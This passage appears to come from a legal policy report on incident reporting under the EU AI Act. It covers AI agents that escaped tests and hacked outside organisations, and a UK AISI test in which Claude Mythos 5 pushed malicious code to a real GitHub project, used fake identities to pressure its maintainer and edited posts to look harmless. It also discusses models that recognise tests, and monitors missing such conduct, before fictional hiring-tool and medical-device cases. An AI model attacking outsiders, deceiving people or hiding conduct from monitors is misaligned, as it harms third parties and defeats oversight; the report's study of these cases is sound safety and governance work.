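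The official's version has little support in the text of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a company's servers is not supplying that company with a model. "Putting into service" fits no better, because it applies only to AI systems and means supplying one for its intended purpose. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent was put into service.

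The phrase "impact on the EU market" resembles the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which refers to a significant impact on the Union market. But that definition describes the risks that providers of certain models must manage, and does not bring a model within the Act's scope. According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus leaking from a laboratory. That comparison is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one.

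Another possible basis is the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) calls it unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. This definition fits a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, but not an accident in a cyber test, even though the accident fits the ordinary meaning of "testing in real-world conditions".

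Outside these exceptions, Article 2(8) still requires a company's tests to comply with other EU law. Victims of an escape may therefore have remedies under data protection or cybersecurity law even if the AI Act does not apply.

### Models that were already on sale

The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when a company places the model on the market. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its prototype, and the European Digital SME Alliance describes Sol as a released product available in Europe. If European customers could already use Sol when the tests ran in early July, the exclusion did not cover OpenAI's tests of it. Article 55 requires providers to keep evaluating such models after release, so the Act covers those evaluations.

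The tested version refused fewer requests than the public one, but it would normally still be part of the released model's lifecycle. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on models treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release.

OpenAI's best argument is that Sol played a secondary role. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the internal prototype "primarily drove" the incident. The AI Office would need the logs to work out which model did what, and can request them under Article 91.

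The prototype's status under the Act may depend on whether it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the two as comparable in scale, but that does not show that they shared a run. If they did, the guidelines would treat them as one model, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI could reply that the guidelines are not binding and that the prototype was a separate model under the Act.

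The same test gives different answers for the five models that the companies named or described.

| Model | Part in the incidents | Whether the testing exclusion protects the company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One of several models in the Hugging Face attack | No, if it was already on sale in the EU |
| OpenAI's research prototype | Main driver of the Hugging Face attack | Probably, unless it shares a pre-training run with a released model |
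| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four runs against one organisation | Only for runs before its release in the EU |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | Only if the run came before its release in the EU |
| Anthropic's research model | Broke into one organisation, then stopped | Probably, unless it shares a pre-training run with a released model |

### Models that a company uses only internally

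OpenAI never intended to sell its prototype. The more natural reading of Article 2(8) is that the exclusion lasts until a model is released, if it ever is. A lawyer for the Commission might argue that the exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, and so does not apply to a model that will never reach it. Under that reading, a company would, oddly, have more freedom to test a future product than a research model.

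The Commission has a better argument in Recital 97, which says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are unaffected. The guidelines adopt the converse, counting a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

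A company that relied on an unreleased model to run its customer service would meet this test. A benchmark run probably would not, because its purpose is to measure the model. But if OpenAI's engineers had also used the prototype to write the code behind ChatGPT, the AI Office could argue that the model was essential to a product, even though it was never for sale.

The recital also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On its own, this would cover nearly any powerful model inside a laboratory. But a recital cannot override Article 2(8), and a provider could argue that no obligations are "relevant" before release. The sentence gives the Commission's position reasonable support, but that position could still lose in court.

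### The argument about risk assessment

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the company breached the Act when it judged the test safe or failed to notice that it was not. The Commission would not have to show that an escaped agent had been "supplied" to anyone, or that the harm counted as a serious incident.

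Article 55 supports the theory because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The Code's risk assessment has to cover loss of control and near misses, so the AI Office could ask what OpenAI did after the warnings that Axios describes.

Anthropic has acknowledged a comparable weakness. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI's models carried out the more sophisticated attack, but Anthropic's failure may be harder to excuse because its models were connected to the internet all along, while OpenAI's escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about.

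A court would still have to reconcile this duty with the exclusion for testing. The most convincing reading is that a provider must be able to show its earlier work once it releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. Under this reading, Anthropic would have to account for the escape of its research model if it later sold that model in the EU. OpenAI would not have to account for its prototype on this basis, because it won't release it.

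The argument is therefore strong for released models but weak for models that stay in the laboratory. Even for a released model, an accident does not prove that the assessment was inadequate. The AI Office would have to show that a careful provider would have foreseen the escape. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that EU product liability law has a similar problem, because manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

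### Whether harm during a test is a serious incident

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems and does not require them to be on the market. A model connected to tools that let it act on a network is an AI system even inside a laboratory, and Recital 115 mentions incidents during development. Harm during a test can therefore fit the definition.

These breaches are harder to match to the four kinds of harm. No public account mentions a death, an injury or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Stolen login details and cleanup costs are not obviously "serious harm to property", since the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems refers to property that becomes unfit for use.

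The criterion covering breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights is more likely to apply, because data protection is one of those rights. Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of live data, which could be such a breach if the rows described people in the EU. Anthropic has not said what the rows contained, and the AI Office would probably want to know.

The Code's separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better than the Act does, but it may not be enough to create a reporting duty.

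Bastians and Herbosch's view that the Hugging Face attack was reportable is easiest to defend if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, because OpenAI then had duties under Article 55 for at least one of the models involved. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have made a serious argument that it had no duties to the AI Office.

RubyGems and the German wiki are weaker cases for a serious-incident report. Soares says the Act requires a report on RubyGems, while Euractiv notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv's caution seems right, because nobody has shown that either case led to one of the four harms. The Next Web points out that such an event has no obvious reporting deadline, even when it shows a model behaving in ways its developer never intended. If the AI Office waits for serious incidents, it will miss many signs of the kind that came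 before the Hugging Face attack.

### What proceedings could achieve

The companies could also invoke the principle that a penalty cannot apply to conduct that predates it. Their duties already applied, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, after both had disclosed the breaches. The Commission could respond by focusing on failings that continued after that date, such as an outdated risk assessment, or on misleading answers to its requests, which can themselves lead to a fine.

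A fine might not make the next test safer. Pandit regards restricting a model's sale as one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or shut the model down. OpenAI has already deactivated its prototype, and regulators cannot withdraw a model from the market if nobody sells it. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they can require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

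The Commission would have to evaluate a model before requesting such a limit, so rules for the next round of tests might come soonest if the companies offered limits themselves and the Commission made them binding.

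## When an outside evaluator's test causes the incident

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outsiders during tests that the companies had set up or commissioned. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, discovered that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had also attacked a real software project and its maintainer during one of the institute's own tests. EU law gives the evaluator no clear role in reporting such an event, although the evaluator usually knows about it first.

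### What happened in the institute's test

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for capture-the-flag exercises like Anthropic's. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools, which meant that, unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to escape to get online. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities.

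Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, it submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

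The institute's choices contributed to the incident. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents broke the rules in some correctly configured runs too. No one was monitoring the agents live, and the institute noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

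The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account on 4 August, it told GitHub, and the two worked together to notify the users the model had contacted. On the day of publication, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The institute's account does not include the date it told Anthropic or mention any EU authority.

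The institute also checked its older tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Replaying the attack

In October, the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on why the model had behaved this way. The researchers started from the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real GitHub.

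They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people. They tested ten models with 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 replays per model.

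Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications in place. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. Its answers changed with more clarifications, and after about four it usually said yes to both.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. That is still a poor result for a direct instruction, but it suggests evaluators should state the limits of a test rather than expect the model to infer them.

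The researchers think Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a project file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. The model treated the file as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

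The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the institute does not know how Anthropic trained the model. The evidence that Mythos 5 attacked more readily than other models is stronger, because Anthropic found the same in its own replays. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

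### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the problem went beyond one incident. In each one, a model had already failed several times at a cyber challenge and could try to solve it by attacking an outsider's software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
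|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

A low attack rate does not always mean that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 4.8 reached its output limit in 153 of its 200 runs and could have had a higher attack rate in a longer test.

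The newer Claude models usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more encouraging. But they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases. The institute therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

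GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result may not predict what it would do on the real internet. The researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

A provider that cited a similar 0% result in its Model Report would therefore give the AI Office weak evidence of safety unless it also reported how often the model had identified the situation as a possible test.

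### An incident that led to a new evaluation

This case links an incident to a new test more directly than any other in the public record. The institute turned the transcript of an attack into an experiment, extended it to 100 scenarios and ran it on models from two companies. The incident involved Anthropic's model, but it also led to a test of a competitor's model, GPT-6 Astra. The institute published a separate report on GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after it discovered the attack.

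No EU rule required any of this. The institute is outside the EU and gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The institute and Anthropic also had to agree on who could see the evidence. A few researchers at the two organisations read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

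The nearest EU equivalent is the Code's rule that a provider must reassess its model when an incident or near miss undermines its safety case. That rule could have required Anthropic to test Mythos 5 again, but not to publish the results or compare the model with OpenAI's. The AI Office also had no obligation to run its own evaluation of the model.

### Who would have to report under EU law

Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents once its model is on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Testing someone else's model does not make an evaluator its provider. At most, an evaluator based in the EU might count as a deployer of the agent, but the Act requires deployers to report serious incidents only with high-risk systems, and a cyber test is not on the high-risk list.

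The answer therefore depends mainly on where the model is sold and what harm the test causes.

| Case | Provider | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the EU market; serious harm to someone in the EU | Reports to the AI Office | No duty |
| Model on the EU market; serious harm to someone elsewhere | Probably reports, because Article 55 does not limit the duty to harm in the EU | No duty |
| Model on the EU market; the attack fails | No incident report, but may have to reassess the model | No duty |
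| Model not on the EU market; serious harm to someone in the EU | Probably no duty | No duty |

The July attack most resembles the third case, and most likely nobody had to report it. The maintainer refused the code, and none of the four kinds of harm in the Act's definition seems to have occurred. The attack also did not clearly cause a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code.

It is also uncertain whether Mythos 5 was on the EU market. Kumari reports that after imposing export controls in June, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations but cleared the related Fable 5 for wider release. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the EU and both models came from the same pre-training run, Mythos 5 would count as already on the market under the Commission's guidelines. Otherwise, Anthropic could rely on the Act's exclusion for testing before release.

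Even when the provider clearly has to report, it depends on the evaluator for the facts. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and this had caused a serious breach. If the institute had told Anthropic on 28 July, the Code's five-day deadline would have been 2 August. If Anthropic had first learned of the attack from the publication on 4 August, it would have had until 9 August. If an evaluator never told the provider, the reporting period might never start.

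A provider may be able to see the attack in its own records. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic, its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic concluded, about one of its own incidents, that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Attacks could be even harder for the provider to detect during AI Office evaluations, because if the Commission has the provider's logging switched off, the evaluators might hold the only record.

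### What the Code asks of the contract

The Code barely covers accidents during outside tests. Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators need relevant expertise and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. Measure 3.5 bars providers from training on test data from evaluators who get access after release, unless those evaluators give permission.

Measure 3.5 also bars the provider from retaliating against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, such as not intentionally using their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety. An evaluator whose agent accidentally attacks a stranger would probably keep this protection. But the protection applies only against the provider, so the maintainer or GitHub could still take legal action. The Record reports that the summer's incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

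The Code does not require a contract to specify who controls the agent's internet access, who watches the test, how soon the evaluator must tell the provider about an accident or who warns the victims. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular shows why it matters to specify who controls internet access. Evaluators can use the same reporting channels as other outsiders, but do not have to.

Contracts can go further. Under an agreement to investigate Anthropic's earlier incidents, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information. Anthropic initially gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend. That agreement covers an investigation after the event, but a testing contract could also require an evaluator to keep its logs and alert the provider within a day.

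### Whether evaluators should have to report

A legal duty on evaluators to report incidents would let the AI Office hear from the people who learn of them first. It would also cover models that are not on the EU market, whose providers may have no obligations to the Office. If the duty included near misses, the Office would hear about attacks like the one in July, which failed only because one person was careful.

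The duty could lead to fewer or weaker tests. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and if some stopped testing because of the duty, more providers could use the Code's exemption for companies that search for an evaluator and find none. Other evaluators might test only with strong filters and no internet access, which is safer for third parties but may reveal less about what a model can do. Evaluators might also be reluctant to search their old transcripts, as the institute did voluntarily, if every discovery exposed them to a fine.

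The British case suggests that disclosure need not deter testing. The institute published an embarrassing account within a week and went on to run thousands of simulated attacks. But it is a government body with secure funding. A small firm that depends on contracts with AI companies has more to lose, both from admitting a mistake and from reporting a client's model to a regulator. It is also less likely to publish voluntarily, so a duty to disclose would make the most difference for such firms.

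An EU duty would probably not have bound the British institute, so it would not have covered the case that best supports having one. A term in the provider's contract could bind evaluators in any country, but the provider would still decide whether to tell the AI Office, and a company about to release a model has reasons to see an accident as minor. The contract should therefore also let the evaluator report directly to the Office, despite any confidentiality agreement. The Code already protects some evaluators from retaliation for publishing their findings, so extending that protection to incident reports would be a small change.

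Neither a duty nor a contract would have stopped the agent in July. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The institute is adding live monitoring and finer controls on internet access to its own tests. The Code could ask providers to check that an evaluator has both before giving it a model with its filters switched off.

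## A hiring tool and a medical device

After an incident involving a model, the AI Office can decide whether to examine anything. National authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, have less discretion because Article 73 requires them to act within seven days of receiving an incident report. Their response also depends on what they already know about the system. This section compares two fictional products that differ sharply in this respect, a hiring tool that only its provider has tested and a diagnostic device whose tests an independent body has reviewed. Both cases are set after the Act's postponed high-risk rules take effect, on 2 December 2027 for hiring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

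### How the provider checks its own hiring tool

Ostrander, a software company in Utrecht, sells Tamis, which ranks job applications for employers. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, as Tamis does.

Ostrander follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it built the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers Tamis in an EU database.

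Between October and December 2027, Ostrander runs Tamis on 20,000 old applications. The tool recommends women 93% as often as men, which is above the company's minimum of 90%. Ostrander had to choose a minimum itself because the Act doesn't set one. Few of the applicants had taken long career breaks, so Ostrander learns little about how Tamis treats people who have.

No outsider has to read these results before Tamis goes on sale on 10 January 2028. Ostrander must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to any authority that makes a reasoned request, but an authority has little reason to ask about a tool that nobody has complained about.

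### Looking for problems after the sale

Article 72 requires Ostrander to collect and analyse data on Tamis's performance throughout the tool's lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. Ostrander must follow a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a template for the plan. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools take effect.

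Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its own guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the guide recommends performance and safety indicators, automatic alerts when they change, and regular accuracy tests.

A discrimination alert works only if someone knows which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often don't record ethnicity, and data protection law restricts its use. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers don't have to use this permission, so a biased tool could run for months without anyone measuring the bias.

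Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice most problems first. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. They warn that the database may be missing many problems that companies fixed privately.

They also report that 87.5% of internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. This comparison is much weaker evidence because they counted how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance. Much of the difference may therefore come from their method.

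### Who reports to whom under Article 73

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a consultation on Article 73 that ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by 6 December 2026, so the interpretations below come from the draft and could change.

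The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know exactly where that was, the European Commission would use the deployer's place of business. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's obligations.

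| Event | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

These are maximum periods. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider that needs more time to investigate can submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

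A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. In the simplest case, it affects people in at least two countries other than those where the breach originated and the provider is based. The Commission would apply the two-day limit only if the infringement is also a serious incident, but Article 73(3) lists widespread infringements and serious incidents as alternatives. A cautious provider might therefore report a widespread infringement even if it doubts that the incident is serious.

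After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, under the Commission's draft, respond to them within 24 hours. The authority must immediately notify the Commission of the incident, even if the authority has taken no action. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

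### A discrimination case, from complaint to report

On Monday 6 March 2028, an analyst at an Austrian hotel group finds that Tamis has recommended 31% of male applicants and 12% of female applicants. The group tells Ostrander the next day.

Ostrander's engineers find the likely cause on 10 March. Tamis marks applicants down for career breaks, and in the hotel group's data most people with long breaks are women who have cared for children. Ostrander switches the tool off for every customer that day. On 14 March, it finds the same pattern at employers in Belgium and Germany.

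| Date in 2028 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Ostrander hears of the problem | The 15-day limit would expire on 22 March |
| 10 March | Ostrander finds the likely cause | If the incident is serious, it must report immediately |
| 14 March | Ostrander finds the pattern in two more countries | The two-day limit for a widespread infringement would expire on 16 March |
| 16 March | Ostrander reports to the Austrian, Belgian and German authorities | Each must take appropriate measures by 23 March |
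| 3 July | The Austrian authority finds that Tamis breaks the Act | Ostrander has until 24 July at the latest to correct it |

Between 10 and 14 March, it is unclear whether Ostrander has anything to report. The Commission's draft would require a breach of fundamental rights "on a large scale" but sets no minimum number of people affected, and Ostrander has seen data from only one employer. If that employer were a small firm with 40 applicants, Ostrander probably wouldn't have to report under the draft, although the literal wording of Article 3(49) might still require it.

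The discovery in Belgium and Germany largely settles the question of scale, so the two-day limit probably applies. The Commission describes a collective interest as one that a group of people share, and equal access to jobs fits that description. Ostrander could still argue that job applicants have no such interest, since the Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions.

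Ostrander does not have to report to the authority in the Netherlands, where it is based and keeps its test records, because no incident occurred there. The Dutch authority would have to get the information from the Commission or other national authorities. If the AI Office supervises the provider, however, the Office must pass incident information to the authority in the provider's home state.

The hotel group's own software could also have contributed, for example if an AI scheduling agent had turned away applicants who could work only part-time. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system and one occurrence cause each incident. They want the Commission to state that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour. The Act already partly allows for this,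 because it covers indirect causes and Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the guidance gives little help to two providers that each believe the other's product was responsible.

### Keeping the evidence

The provider could easily remove the penalty for career breaks, but doing so could destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

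The Commission's draft applies the rule to software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and edited logs. Under the draft, the provider has to notify the authority of any change that could hinder its assessment. This interpretation is sensible but goes further than the Act, which restricts investigations and does not mention repairs.

The provider has to inform the authority but does not need its permission to change the system, so Ostrander can send a short notice and repair the tool the same afternoon. Unless Ostrander keeps a copy, an authority that wants to examine the original version would have to act quickly. The Act would protect evidence better if it expressly required the provider to save the system, its settings and its logs before making any change.

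Switching Tamis off avoids the conflict because it stops the harm without altering the system. It is harder to switch off software that a hospital or power company cannot do without.

### How the report leads to an audit

The seven-day duty refers to Article 19 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which requires authorities to have products that present a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if no other measure would remove the risk. Authorities must base their decision on an assessment of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. In the first week, the Austrian authority therefore has to decide how dangerous Tamis is and whether it needs to act beyond Ostrander's own suspension, but it does not have to audit the tool in that time.

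Under Article 79, an authority must audit an AI system, which the Act calls an evaluation, if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements for the system. Article 79 does not mention incident reports, but Ostrander's report, with figures from three countries, would very probably give the authority sufficient reason.

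Unlike this obligation, the AI Office's power over models is discretionary under Article 92. An authority still has some discretion, because it judges whether the reason is sufficient, but it would struggle to justify doing nothing about Tamis. Article 79 sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and Ostrander's takes more than three months.

Under Article 74, the authority can demand full access to the documentation and to the data that Ostrander used to train and test Tamis, to the extent necessary. Staff in Vienna now see the 2027 tests for the first time and notice how few applicants had career breaks. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the data and documents, or found them insufficient. The staff found the problem in the test data, so the authority probably doesn't need the code.

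The Austrian equality body can also obtain the file by asking the market surveillance authority under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus. The authority must provide the documents without undue delay, requesting them from Ostrander or the employer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether Tamis discriminated unlawfully, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests. A test result, an incident report and an equality investigation can therefore inform one another, but only once the authority has a reason to open the file.

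Rejected applicants can also start the process. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But an applicant will rarely know how the tool treated other applicants, and a single rejection may not give the authority enough reason to evaluate the tool.

On 3 July, the Austrian authority concludes that Tamis does not meet the Act's requirements on training data. It orders corrective action and may set a deadline of at most 15 working days, here 24 July. If Ostrander does not comply, the authority can restrict or withdraw Tamis in Austria. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and every other authority must restrict Tamis.

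A tool that passes its evaluation may still be unsafe. Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that presents a risk even though it complies with the Act.

### When a repair requires a new assessment

Ostrander decides to retrain Tamis on data that include more people with career breaks. It must repeat the conformity assessment if the retraining counts as a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines that as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Ostrander did not plan the retraining, and the change is meant to restore compliance, so it very probably qualifies. A small correction to the user interface would not qualify.

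Ostrander does the new assessment itself, as before. The Austrian authority can examine the results because it has an open case, but the Act does not require it to approve the new version before Ostrander sells it. If Ostrander had found and fixed the bias before it harmed anyone, it might have retested Tamis without an authority reading either set of results.

Article 20 partly closes this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities immediately when it learns that the system presents a risk. Unlike incident reporting, this duty can cover a danger that the provider discovers before any harm occurs. It still depends on the provider recognising the problem as a risk, and Ostrander's own 90% limit helps determine what it recognises.

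The exemption for older tools gives some providers a reason to avoid major repairs. If Ostrander had launched Tamis before 2 December 2027, the tool would stay exempt if left unchanged, but retraining it could bring it under all the high-risk rules.

### How a notified body reviews a medical device

Corvane, a company in Galway, makes Nodula, software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. A missed tumour can seriously harm a patient, so the EU's Medical Device Regulation places Nodula in class IIb, the second-highest of its four main risk classes. Corvane therefore needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell the software.

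The notified body audits Corvane's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. For devices in this class, it may review the documentation of only one representative device in each group of similar products. If Corvane sold several scan-reading programs, the notified body might not read Nodula's file in detail.

Under Article 43, the same assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Parts of Annex VII also apply, so the notified body can examine training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own. If other ways of checking are insufficient, it can demand access to the trained model. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

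Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can also check AI requirements if the authorities have confirmed certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus entered into force. The preamble describes their temporary power as lasting 18 months, but the article sets only a deadline for applying. If the preamble is right, a body still waiting for designation in spring 2028 could not assess Nodula against the AI requirements when Corvane needs a certificate.

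Corvane receives its certificate on 21 August 2028 and begins selling Nodula on 2 October. In tests on 3,000 scans, the software found 94% of tumours, but 71% of the scans came from men. The notified body saw these figures but did not ask for separate results for women. An outside check makes such a mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

### A missed diagnosis, from scan to report

On 15 January 2029, Nodula marks a woman's scan in a Lisbon hospital as clear. The radiologist relies on it and sends her home. On 14 May, she returns with a cancer that has spread, and a second radiologist finds the tumour on the January scan. The hospital tells Corvane on 16 May.

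The Commission describes nearly the same case in its draft guidance, in which an AI system classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that they would otherwise have identified easily. The patient's injury meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but Corvane does not report it under Article 73. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights because device law has its own reporting system, known as vigilance.

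Under that system, Corvane reports to the Portuguese authority for medical devices. The deadlines resemble those in the AI Act: two days for a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days otherwise. Corvane's risk file lists missed tumours, so the injury was probably not "unanticipated", which would make the deadline 31 May rather than 26 May.

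Vigilance covers more than Article 73. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health. Suppose the first radiologist had noticed the tumour and ignored Nodula's result. The AI Act would not treat this near miss as a serious incident, but Corvane might still have to report it under device law. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents.

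If Corvane takes corrective action to reduce a risk of death or serious harm, it must warn users through a field safety notice, so other hospitals also learn what happened. By contrast, when an incident involves a model, competitors and customers may hear nothing unless the provider or the AI Office decides to tell them.

### When the notified body returns

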